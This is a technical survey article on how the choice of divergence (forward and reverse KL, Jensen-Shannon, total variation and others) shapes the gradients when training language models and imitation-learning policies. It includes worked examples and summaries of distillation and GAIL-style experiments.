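# Choice of divergence in training sequence models, and the gradients it induces

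## Background: targets, divergences and the gradient they share

A sequence model assigns a probability to every possible string of symbols. The best-known examples are language models, whose symbols are tokens (words or fragments of words). Training usually brings the model's distribution closer to a target distribution, and a divergence measures how far apart the two are. The common divergences all reach zero only when model and target coincide, so the choice among them would hardly affect the result for a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data and training time. Actual models fall short of their targets, so the choice of divergence affects both what they end up producing and which tokens each training step makes more likely.

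When a model learns from human text, the target is the unknown distribution behind that text, and training has access only to samples from it. In distillation, the target is a large "teacher" model, and the smaller "student" can usually be trained on the teacher's probability for every token. In imitation learning, the target is an expert's behaviour, such as how a driver steers. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, the implicit target is the reference model, from which training starts, reweighted towards outputs that earn a high reward. Which divergences are feasible depends partly on whether one can sample from the target, evaluate its probabilities, or both. Below, p is the target and q is the model being trained.

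### From logits to sequences

At each step a language model reads the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, and computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function turns them into next-token probabilities:

q(v | s) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here s is the prefix, v is a token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits matter. The probability of a complete output y of L tokens, given a prompt x, is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

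q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) · q(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · q(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Training adjusts the network's parameters, which changes the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss with respect to the parameters is a sum over prefixes. Each term is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at that prefix (the logit gradient) multiplied by the derivative of those logits with respect to the parameters. The second factor depends only on the network, so it is the same for every loss. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) compare training objectives through their logit gradients because all the differences between the objectives arise there.

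### The family of f-divergences

Most of the divergences in use belong to one family. Take a convex function f on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0, the generator. The corresponding f-divergence is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ_v q(v) · f( p(v)/q(v) )

The argument of f is the density ratio r = p/q. The model gives an outcome too little probability when r is above 1 and too much when r is below 1. An outcome can be the next token at a given prefix or a whole sequence. Because f is convex and r averages to 1 under q, the average of f(r) under q is at least f(1) = 0, so an f-divergence is never negative.

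| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | u ln u | Σ p ln(p/q) |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | −ln u | Σ q ln(q/p) |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)] | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | ½ Σ abs(p − q) |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | Σ (p − q)²/q |
| Alpha family | (u^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)) | (Σ p^α q^(1−α) − 1) / (α(α − 1)) |

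Forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages over the target and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the target. Reverse KL averages over the model and becomes infinite if the model gives positive probability to an outcome that is impossible under the target. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both infinities by comparing the target and the model with their midpoint, and it never exceeds ln 2. Total variation is at most 1. Chi-squared divergence has the model's probability in the denominator, so a single outcome to which the model gives far too little probability can dominate the sum. The alpha family tends to forward KL as α approaches 1 and to reverse KL as α approaches 0, and at α = 2 it equals half the chi-squared divergence.

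The generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence replaces the midpoint with λp + (1 − λ)q and weights the two KL terms by λ and 1 − λ. It vanishes as λ goes to 0 or 1. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that, after division by the factor that makes it vanish, it tends to forward KL as λ goes to 0 and to reverse KL as λ goes to 1.

Adding c(u − 1) to a generator f, for any constant c, leaves the divergence unchanged, because the added terms sum to c(1 − 1) = 0. Two papers can therefore give different generators for the same loss.

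### Deriving the common gradient

Fix one prefix and ask how D_f changes when the logit of token v moves. The derivation has two ingredients. The first is the derivative of a single term q·f(p/q) with respect to q, which is f(r) − r f′(r). It is convenient to name the negative of this expression:

a(r) = r f′(r) − f(r)

The other ingredient is the derivative of the softmax. Raising z_v changes the probability of each token w at the rate q(w)·(1[w = v] − q(v)), where the bracket 1[w = v] equals 1 if w is v and 0 otherwise. Token v gains, and every other token loses in proportion to its own probability. Putting the two together gives

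∂D_f/∂z_v = −Σ_w a(r_w) q(w) (1[w = v] − q(v)) = −q(v) · [ a(r_v) − Σ_w q(w) a(r_w) ]

Gradient descent moves against the derivative. Per unit of step size, the logit of v therefore changes by

push(v) = q(v) · [ a(r_v) − average of a(r) under q ]

This is the token-level half of a lemma by Strauss and colleagues. Their version has an extra factor, the probability that the model generates the prefix, because they study training on model-generated sequences.

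For forward KL, f(u) = u ln u gives a(r) = r. The average of r under q is 1, and the push becomes q(p/q − 1) = p − q: each logit moves by the plain difference between the target's probability and the model's. For reverse KL, f(u) = −ln u gives a(r) = ln r − 1. The constant cancels against its own average, and the average of ln r under q is −KL(q‖p), which leaves

push(v) = q(v) · [ ln(p(v)/q(v)) + KL(q‖p) ]

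Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive the same two expressions and point out the factor q(v) in the reverse-KL one. This factor makes a token's gradient vanish as the model's probability for that token goes to zero, even if the target gives it high probability, so a model trained with reverse KL is slow to learn tokens to which it assigns low probability.

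The pushes always sum to zero. The derivative of a is u f″(u), which is nonnegative because f is convex, so a never decreases as the ratio grows. All f-divergences therefore rank the tokens' brackets in the same order, and none pushes down the token with the highest ratio. They differ in how steeply a rises, and therefore in which tokens in the middle of the ranking they push up or down. In the alpha family, a(r) is r^α/α up to a constant, so the leading part of the push is p^α q^(1−α)/α. The exponent on the model's own probability q is 1 at α = 0, zero at α = 1 and negative above 1, where the leading part grows as q shrinks.

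Notation differs between papers. Zucchet and Linderman, for instance, invert the ratio to t = q/p and average over the target, so that D = Σ p·g(q/p). In their convention t ln t generates reverse KL and −ln t generates forward KL, the opposite of the table above. The two conventions are related by f(u) = u·g(1/u), which turns g(t) = t ln t into −ln u and g(t) = −ln t into u ln u. Substituting this relation into the definition of a gives a(r) = −g′(q/p), so the push is the same function of p and q in either convention.

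### An example with three tokens

Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, that the target is p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and that the model has q = (0.9, 0.01, 0.09). The model is far too sure of token 1, has almost missed token 2, and is nearly right about token 3. The density ratios are 0.556, 40 and 1.11. Applying the formula gives these pushes:

| Divergence | a(r), constants dropped | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 2's share of the upward push |
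|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | r | −0.400 | +0.390 | +0.010 | 98% |
| Alpha family, α = ½ | 2√r | −0.150 | +0.110 | +0.041 | 73% |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ ln((1 + r)/2) | −0.027 | +0.016 | +0.011 | 59% |
| Reverse KL | ln r | −0.095 | +0.042 | +0.053 | 44% |
| Total variation | ½ sign(r − 1) | −0.090 | +0.009 | +0.081 | 10% |
| Chi-squared | r² | −14.47 | +15.84 | −1.36 | 100% |

The last column is more informative than the absolute sizes because Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, rescales its steps and, as Zucchet and Linderman note, is almost unaffected by the overall scale of the loss.

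All six losses lower token 1. Forward KL gives nearly all of the compensating increase to token 2, which has most of the shortfall in probability. Reverse KL gives slightly more to token 3, which has little shortfall. The bracket for token 2 is seven times as large (4.17 against 0.59), but the model's probability for token 3 is nine times as large, and the size of the push is the product of the two. Jensen-Shannon behaves like a damped reverse KL with the midpoint in place of the target, and it modestly favors token 2. Under total variation, the brackets differ only according to whether the model is above or below the target. Tokens 2 and 3 are both below, so they get identical brackets, and the upward push is split between them 1 to 9, in proportion to the model's existing probabilities.

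At the opposite extreme, chi-squared lowers token 3's logit even though the target gives that token more probability than the model does. This happens because token 2's squared ratio of 1,600 raises the average of r² to 16.4, and token 3's squared ratio of 1.23 is below that average.

The change in a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. If the logits are free parameters and the step size is 1, one forward-KL step takes q to about (0.851, 0.021, 0.128). Token 2's probability has doubled, and token 3's has risen from 0.09 past its target of 0.10, because the softmax redistributes what token 1 loses in proportion to the remaining weights. One reverse-KL step gives about (0.886, 0.011, 0.103).

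### Gradients from sampled tokens

The formula above needs p and q for the whole vocabulary, which may contain more than a hundred thousand tokens. When that takes too much computation, or when only samples of the target exist, training has to estimate the sum from a single sampled token. This is easy with forward KL, where one draws a token y from the target and follows the gradient of ln q(y). On human text, this is ordinary next-token training with the cross-entropy loss.

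Reverse KL takes its average over the model, and here a naive approach fails completely. Suppose one draws y from q and differentiates the sampled value ln q(y) − ln p(y). The target does not depend on the parameters, so the result is the gradient of ln q(y), and its average under q is the gradient of Σ q = 1, which is zero. The estimate is pure noise, because it ignores that the distribution from which y came also changes. The remedy is the score-function gradient, which multiplies the sampled value by the gradient of the log-probability. In the form that Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, state as a proposition,

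∇ KL(q‖p) = E_{y∼q} [ (ln q(y) − ln p(y)) · ∇ ln q(y) ]

Minimising reverse KL is then the same as running REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from reinforcement learning, with reward ln p(y) − ln q(y) for each sampled token y. The derivative of ln q(y) with respect to z_v is 1[y = v] − q(v), and averaging the reward times this derivative over y drawn from q gives exactly the reverse-KL push derived earlier.

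The same method works for any generator. Because q appears inside f as well as in the sampling, the full gradient of D_f is −E_{y∼q}[ a(r) ∇ ln q(y) ], and the correct reward for a sampled token is a(r). An implementer might instead use −f(r) as the reward and freeze it with a stop-gradient, so that the software treats it as a constant. *OPD+* (2026), a paper on distillation with student-written sequences, argues that this can bias the gradient. Reverse KL at a fixed prefix is unaffected, because −f(r) = ln r differs from a(r) only by a constant and the omitted term averages to zero. For other generators the problem is serious. In the three-token example, a frozen forward-KL reward of −r ln r produces average pushes of about (+1.37, −1.46, +0.10), where the correct ones are (−0.40, +0.39, +0.01), so training would raise the token that is already too likely and suppress the one that the model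 makes too unlikely.

Even the correct reward can be noisy. With forward KL and samples from q, token 2 appears once in a hundred draws on average, and has a reward of 40 when it does.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

Practitioners mostly choose between the two KL directions using a rule of thumb about modes, the separate regions where a distribution has much of its probability. Forward KL is described as mode-covering because its terms p ln(p/q) grow without limit as the model's probability q approaches zero where the target's probability p is positive. The model therefore spreads out to cover the whole target distribution. Reverse KL is described as mode-seeking because it penalises probability placed where the target has little but does not directly penalise omissions, so the model may cover only part of the target distribution.

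A two-token example shows how forward and reverse KL differ. Suppose the target produces the strings AA and BB with probability ½ each, and the model picks A with probability s at each position independently. Forward KL is minimized at s = ½, where its value is ln 2. The model then covers both AA and BB, but it puts half its probability on AB and BA, which the target never produces. Reverse KL is infinite for any s strictly between 0 and 1, because the model then gives AB and BA positive probability. Its minima are at s = 1 and s = 0, where the model produces only AA or only BB, and its value is again ln 2.

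The example depends on the model's poor memory, because a model that could reproduce the target would do so under either loss. Strauss and colleagues make a related complaint about the rule of thumb: it describes only coarsely the distribution that training arrives at, and doesn't specify which modes the model learns, in what order or how efficiently. In the three-token example, a softmax over three free logits can match any target with positive probabilities, so both KL directions have the same optimum, but they distribute the first step very differently across the logits. The rule also has exceptions as a description of the end point, since reverse KL can leave a model more spread out than its target when the target is too hard to fit.

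### Agreement near the target

Once the model is close to the target, the choice of a smooth f-divergence stops mattering except for scale. If every ratio r is close to 1, one can replace a(r) by its tangent at 1. The slope there is f″(1), and the push becomes approximately

push(v) ≈ f″(1) · (p(v) − q(v))

This is the forward-KL push times a constant. The constant is 1 for both KL directions and the whole alpha family, ¼ for Jensen-Shannon, and 2 for chi-squared as defined in the table. The result is classical in information geometry, which treats families of distributions as curved spaces.

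When the model in the example moves to q = (0.52, 0.39, 0.09), forward and reverse KL already agree, both giving pushes of about (−0.020, +0.010, +0.010). Jensen-Shannon gives a quarter of that. Total variation is the exception because its generator has a kink at 1, and so no second derivative there. Its pushes are about (−0.250, +0.203, +0.047). They do not shrink as the model approaches the target, so a fixed step size will keep overshooting.

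Zucchet and Linderman add the condition that the ratio must be near 1 on every token. A small average KL does not ensure this, because the average weights each token by its probability. A token with p = 0.001 and q = 0.000001 contributes less than 0.01 to forward KL, so the two distributions can look almost identical, yet the forward-KL gradient on its logit is roughly 145 times the size of the reverse-KL gradient. Such cases are common in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, which limits how far the equivalence holds in practice.

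### Who writes the prefixes

Everything so far concerned a single prefix. Training also requires choosing which prefixes to train on, and this choice is separate from the choice of divergence. Training is off-policy if the prefixes come from the target or a fixed dataset, and on-policy if the model generates them itself and the target only supplies next-token probabilities at each one.

In the literature the two choices often arrive as a package. The reason is the chain rule for KL over whole sequences. Sequence-level forward KL equals the sum of token-level forward KLs at prefixes that the target writes; sequence-level reverse KL equals the sum of token-level reverse KLs at prefixes that the model writes. Sampling encourages the same pairing, because a token drawn from the target directly gives an estimate of forward KL and a token drawn from the model an estimate of reverse KL. Neither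 reason binds anyone who writes the loss at the token level and computes it over the full vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues lay out the four combinations and match each with an established training method:

| | Forward KL at each prefix | Reverse KL at each prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Target writes the prefixes | supervised fine-tuning on teacher outputs | a form of offline reinforcement learning |
| Model writes the prefixes | DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches | on-policy distillation in its usual form |

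When the model generates its own prefixes, a change in the parameters also changes which prefixes occur. The complete gradient therefore includes a term for each token's effect on later losses. Most implementations approximate the gradient by dropping this term with a stop-gradient on the sampling. According to Zucchet and Linderman, the omission biases the gradient but reduces its variance considerably. It also means that on-policy training with token-level reverse KL has the same loss value as sequence-level reverse KL but does not follow its gradient.

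Two groups have varied prefix source and KL direction separately. Zhao and colleagues distilled Qwen3 teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematical problems. With all else fixed, replacing teacher-written prefixes with student-written ones raised average accuracy by 1.80 percentage points, and by 3.55 points when training used sequences of 4,096 tokens. Replacing forward KL with reverse KL, again with all else fixed, raised average accuracy by 2.45 points, but did not consistently raise the share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts. Student-written prefixes also require more computation, because the student must keep generating text during training, whereas the teacher's outputs and probabilities can be stored and reused.

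Piskorz and colleagues reached a different conclusion with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-generated prefixes and 73% with teacher-generated ones. Across prefix sources and learning rates, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% under forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% under reverse KL. On an arithmetic task, they then varied the prefixes continuously from text that is probable only under the teacher to text that is probable only under the student. At the lower of two learning rates, accuracy under forward KL varied by 5.2 points over the whole range, while accuracy under reverse KL was much higher with prefixes that are more probable under the student.

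The gradients may explain this. Each forward-KL push p − q lies between −1 and 1, so a small change in the mix of prefixes can change the update only a little. The reverse-KL push is unbounded. If a model splits its probability equally between two tokens and the target gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the push on that token is −3.5. At one in a trillion, it is −6.9. A few such prefixes can dominate a batch.

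The two studies disagree about whether student-written prefixes help in general and which direction of KL is the safer default, but differences in their set-ups could explain this. Piskorz and colleagues used learning rates 20 to 100 times higher than Zhao and colleagues did, and in their own tests higher rates hurt reverse KL in particular. Their main tasks also had short answers, averaging roughly 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves a student little room to drift away from the teacher's prefixes. In a further experiment with answers of about 622 tokens, student-written prefixes with reverse KL gave the best accuracy at the lower learning rate, in line with Zhao and colleagues, though each condition was run only once. Student-written prefixes helped more clearly on a harder version of the arithmetic task that the students had not trained on, where they improved accuracy by 10 to 15% under both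 directions of KL.

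## Imitation learning in control: matching an expert's states and actions

The way a model drifts from its training prefixes has a close parallel in robotics. A robot or simulated vehicle observes a state s, such as its position and speed, and takes an action a, such as a steering angle. Its policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. States correspond to prefixes and actions to next tokens, but the next state also depends on the environment's physics, for which the learner usually has no formula. Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations, without a reward for success at the task.

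### Compounding errors and the occupancy measure

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. In language modelling, this procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it minimises forward KL to the demonstrated answers.

Behaviour cloning provides no training signal in states the expert never reached. Suppose a cloned driver errs in 1% of the expert's states and never recovers from an error. Over 100 steps, it then spends an average of 37 steps off course. If it could correct each error immediately, it would average only 1. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this problem by letting the learner drive, asking the expert for the right action in every state the learner reached, and retraining on the growing dataset. It needs an expert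 who is available throughout training.

Another remedy is to match the states as well as the actions. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to 1. For tasks with a fixed number of steps T, *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses the plain average over the steps. Imitation means minimising D_f(p‖q), where p is the expert's occupancy measure and q is the learner's. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the choice of discrepancy central to this formulation.

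Forward KL shows what occupancy matching adds to behaviour cloning, because it splits into two parts:

KL(p‖q) = KL(p(s)‖q(s)) + E_{s∼p} KL(π_E(·|s)‖π(·|s))

Here π_E is the expert's policy. Behaviour cloning minimises only the second term, the cloning loss. The first term, the state mismatch, can be much larger. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between occupancy measures never exceeds the divergence between distributions over whole trajectories, since averaging over time discards information. For forward KL, the trajectory divergence is T times the cloning loss, so the state mismatch can be up to T − 1 times that loss.

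### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

The learner has samples from p and q but a formula for neither. The way around this is to write the convex generator f as the upper envelope of its tangent lines:

f(u) = max_t [ t·u − f*(t) ], with f*(t) = max_u [ u·t − f(u) ]

The function f* is the convex conjugate of f. Setting u = p/q, multiplying by q and summing over all state-action pairs gives, for any function T,

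D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p[ T(s, a) ] − E_q[ f*(T(s, a)) ]

Both averages can be estimated from samples. The two sides are equal if T(s, a) = f′(r), where r = p/q is the density ratio. A neural network called the discriminator serves as T and is trained to make the right-hand side as large as the network allows. The policy affects only the last term, so it is trained by reinforcement learning with f*(T) as the reward for each step, and the two updates alternate. Ke and colleagues named this scheme f-VIM, and Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, independently proposed nearly the same one as f-MAX.

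With a perfect discriminator, the reward is f*(f′(r)) = r f′(r) − f(r). This is the function a(r) from the common gradient of f-divergences, so with a(r) held fixed, any small policy change that raises its average lowers the divergence.

The best-known methods fit this pattern. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier D to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. A perfect classifier outputs D = p/(p + q), and the reward −ln(1 − D) then equals ln(1 + r). Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL) uses the same classifier with the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals ln r. The table gives these rewards, without constant factors or offsets, and their values for pairs that the expert visits 0.1, 1 and 10 times as often as the learner.

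| Method | Divergence | Reward | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-VIM | Forward KL | r | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| AIRL, RKL-VIM | Reverse KL | ln r | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon | ln(1 + r) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
| f-VIM with total variation | Total variation | ½ sign(r − 1) | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL (intended) | −r ln r | 0.23 | 0 | −23.0 |

The offsets are harmless if every episode has the same length. But in tasks that end when the robot falls over, a constant bonus at each step favours staying upright, whatever the expert did.

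Unlike the other rewards, FAIRL's falls steeply as r rises above 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed it after mistakenly concluding that the reward r gives no training signal for forward KL, because its average under the learner is Σ q·(p/q) = 1 for every policy. A policy-gradient step treats the reward as fixed while the policy changes, so the gradient of Σ q·r is Σ (p/q)·∇q. This equals the gradient of Σ p ln q, which is the direction that lowers forward KL.

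The FAIRL reward −r ln r has the intended average, −KL(p‖q), but holding it fixed gives the wrong gradient, as in the three-token example. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still lists −r ln r as the forward-KL reward. FAIRL can work despite this because −r ln r increases with r when r is below 1/e, or about 0.37. An untrained learner mostly visits state-action pairs that the expert rarely visits, where r is small and the reward pushes the learner towards the expert.

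### Behaviour cloning, GAIL and DAgger as three divergences

Ke and colleagues use the framework to classify older algorithms. In the forward KL between trajectory distributions, the environment's transition probabilities appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel. This leaves the log-probability of the expert's actions in the expert's states, which is the behaviour-cloning objective. Of the divergences they consider, this is the only one a learner can measure directly from demonstrations. Choosing Jensen-Shannon in the variational bound yields GAIL, apart from an entropy bonus that GAIL adds to keep the policy random.

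The link between DAgger and total variation is looser. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so one can swap the expert's policy for the learner's one step at a time and add up the differences. This gives

TV(trajectories) ≤ T · E_{s∼q} TV(π_E, π) ≤ T · √( E_{s∼q} KL(π_E‖π) )

DAgger minimises the KL under the square root in an upper bound on total variation, which lowers the bound. Total variation is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if the average KL is below 1/T², where T is the number of steps in the task. For 1,000 steps, the threshold is 10⁻⁶.

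Ke and colleagues use this connection to explain a known failure of DAgger. A learner could leave a race track at once and from then on copy exactly what the expert would do off the track. Its loss would be zero in nearly all the states it visits, although the expert never visits them. The reverse KL between trajectories would be very large, because the learner's trajectories are improbable under the expert.

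For reverse KL, the chain rule gives an equality instead of a bound. If an expert answers queries during training, the learner can therefore minimise reverse KL action by action, as a student model does with its teacher in on-policy distillation.

### Averaging between valid actions

Ke and colleagues focus their main argument on tasks with several good solutions. For example, an expert driver approaching a tree passes it on the left or the right with equal probability. If the learner's policy is a Gaussian distribution over steering angles with a fixed width, maximum likelihood centres it on the mean of the expert's angles, which is straight ahead, and the learner hits the tree.

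Forward KL leads to this outcome because it is mode-covering. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so it favours a policy that always turns left or always turns right. Ke and colleagues argue that this is the safer way to fail, since the resulting trajectories at least resemble some of the expert's. Jensen-Shannon divergence can produce either behaviour.

Their smallest experiment has one state and three actions. The expert chooses a and b with probability ½ each and never chooses c. The learner may pick only among three policies: always a, always b, or a mixed policy that chooses a and b with probability 0.28 each and c with probability 0.44. The divergences follow from the definitions:

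| Divergence from the expert | Always a (or always b) | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.580 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.216 | 0.184 |
| Reverse KL | 0.693 | infinite |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon both select the mixed policy, which takes the forbidden action 44% of the time. However, a small change in the mixed policy would change the Jensen-Shannon result. The two values in the Jensen-Shannon row are equal when the mixed policy chooses a and b with probability 0.25 each, and below that probability Jensen-Shannon selects a single action, as reverse KL does. Ke and colleagues varied this probability and found that Jensen-Shannon lies between the two KLs.

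Another experiment used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre, where the expert goes around either side. The learner's moves had control noise of 0.14 and transition noise of 0.15. Enumerating every policy and computing the exact divergences showed that the best policy under reverse KL goes around one side, while the best under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon goes through the middle. Training with discriminators and policy gradients gave the same pattern in both environments. Estimates from samples tended to understate forward KL and Jensen-Shannon more than reverse KL.

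As in the example with the strings AA and BB, these results depend on the policy being unable to represent the expert. In a given state, a policy with a softmax over discrete actions can turn left half the time and right half the time without ever going straight, but a policy with a Gaussian over a continuous angle can't.

The larger experiments of Ke and colleagues do not test the argument, because each simulated expert, trained by reinforcement learning, had only one way of acting. On six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, both GAIL and RKL-VIM got stuck until Ke and colleagues added the true task reward with a weight of 0.2. RKL-VIM then reached higher returns than GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and about equal returns on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. Because both methods received the true reward, these comparisons do not measure imitation alone.

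### Matching states or reversing the KL

AIRL and GAIL differ from behaviour cloning in that they match the expert's states and do not use forward KL. Either difference could explain why adversarial methods get better results. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL to try to separate the two explanations. It was meant to match states under forward KL, so comparing it with behaviour cloning would show the effect of matching states, and comparing it with AIRL would show the effect of the KL's direction.

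The experiments used 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept, and three random seeds per setting. The table shows the average return (total task reward) when the policy takes its most likely action.

| Method and demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL, 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
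| FAIRL, 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Behaviour cloning, 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL, 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL, 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

AIRL and FAIRL perform similarly, and both do much better than behaviour cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from state matching rather than from the direction of the KL. They leave open whether mode-seeking helps, since testing that would require experts with several ways of acting.

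The comparison is weaker than it looks because the FAIRL reward does not follow the forward-KL gradient. FAIRL's policies also appear to have been less random than AIRL's, which fits poorly with a mode-covering method. When the policies sampled their actions at random, AIRL's return on Hopper with 32 demonstrations fell from 3,425 to 2,524, while FAIRL's barely changed, from 3,428 to 3,415. The tuning could explain the difference, because it covered reward scales of 64 to 256 for FAIRL and 2 to 16 for AIRL, and a larger scale reduces the influence of the entropy bonus.

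DAgger offers better evidence for their conclusion. It uses the same forward KL on actions as behaviour cloning but trains on different states, and it matches or beats the adversarial methods on all four robots. However, it had a data advantage, because the expert labelled the states from 8,000 steps of the learner's behaviour in each of 200 rounds.

In the same paper, Ghasemipour and colleagues also matched states without actions. Using reverse KL, they trained a simulated arm to trace a sine wave on an imaginary cylinder, with only points generated by a short script as the target. However, two different policies can visit the same states equally often, and *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without action labels, warns that matching states does not in general ensure expert-like behaviour.

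### Exploding gradients and bounded rewards

*Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (Arumugam, Dey and colleagues, 2020) applied f-VIM to larger tasks. The runs with forward and reverse KL failed to finish in every environment because the policy gradients exploded. With forward KL the reward is exp(V − 1), where V is the discriminator's raw output, so a modest error in V becomes a large error in the reward. With reverse KL the reward is linear in V but still unbounded. Ghasemipour and colleagues had avoided the problem by clipping the discriminator's output to the range [−10, 10].

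Arumugam and colleagues instead fix the reward and derive the discriminator from it. They set the reward to σ(V), where the sigmoid function σ keeps it between 0 and 1, and use T = f*⁻¹(σ(V)) in the variational bound. Large values can then occur only in the discriminator's loss, where ordinary backpropagation handles them better.

One study compared four divergences on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, with 20 demonstrations and ten random seeds. The learning curves differed, but every divergence eventually produced a near-optimal policy on all four robots. Final performance varied with the divergence when the learner saw only the expert's states and had to match pairs of successive states. Forward KL and total variation then did well on Hopper, reverse KL on HalfCheetah, and Jensen-Shannon and total variation on Walker. On Ant, whose observations have 111 dimensions, no divergence produced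 a policy that performed nearly as well as the expert.

The success of forward KL contradicts the claim that its reward carries no signal. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this success to an imperfect discriminator, but the gradient shows that forward KL should work with a perfect one too.

Bounding the reward between 0 and 1 also changes the divergences, because even with a perfect discriminator, the reward no longer distinguishes every value of r, the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's. The forward-KL reward becomes the smaller of r and 1, so the learner gets no more reward when r is 10 than when r is 1. The reverse-KL reward, ln r − 1 before clipping, stays at 0 until r exceeds e (about 2.7) and reaches its maximum at e². The near-equal results in standard imitation therefore concern truncated versions of these divergences.

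### Learning the divergence

*f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) learns the divergence during training. It represents f* with a small neural network whose architecture guarantees convexity. The condition f(1) = 0 means that the minimum of f*(u) − u must be zero. After each update, the algorithm estimates this minimum, δ, by gradient descent and restores the condition by replacing f*(u) with f*(u − δ/2) − δ/2.

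The discriminator and the f* network are trained together to maximize the estimated divergence, on the reasoning that a larger measured discrepancy leaves the learner more room to improve. In principle, however, this objective has no maximum over all f-divergences unless learner and expert already agree, because multiplying f by 1,000 gives another valid generator and a divergence 1,000 times as large. The result must therefore depend partly on the network's size and the length of training.

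Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six control tasks with varying numbers of demonstrations, 23 settings in all, and it had or tied for the highest average return in 19. On Walker with 25 demonstrations, it scored 5,148, compared with 4,599 for AIRL, 3,816 for GAIL, 2,018 for behaviour cloning and 5,657 for the expert. On Hopper with 4 demonstrations, behaviour cloning scored higher than the method, 3,129 to 2,996.

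In these experiments, behaviour cloning reached 89% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, whereas in the tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues it reached about a tenth of DAgger's return on the same robot with 32. AIRL and RKL-VIM both minimise reverse KL, but they estimate it through different lower bounds. On HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, AIRL scored 4,501 and RKL-VIM 2,952, while on Walker with 4 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,327 and RKL-VIM 3,577. Because two methods that minimise the same divergence can differ this much, f-GAIL's lead over its rivals is weak evidence that its learned divergence is the cause.

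## Supervised training on fixed text: cross-entropy and its replacements

Fine-tuning on human text, like imitation learning, provides samples from the target p but not its probabilities. Language-model training rarely uses a discriminator to make up for the missing probabilities, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, needs only samples. Several groups have proposed replacement losses that also need only samples but are based on other divergences.

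### Why cross-entropy needs only samples

At a given prefix, the cross-entropy between the text and the model splits into two parts:

−Σ_v p(v) ln q(v) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is at that prefix. It does not depend on the model, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises forward KL, and even a perfect model has a loss of H(p). The cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(y) over tokens y drawn from p, and every token in the corpus is such a draw. An observed token y pushes the logit of each token v by 1[v = y] − q(v). Averaged over y, this equals the forward-KL push, p(v) − q(v).

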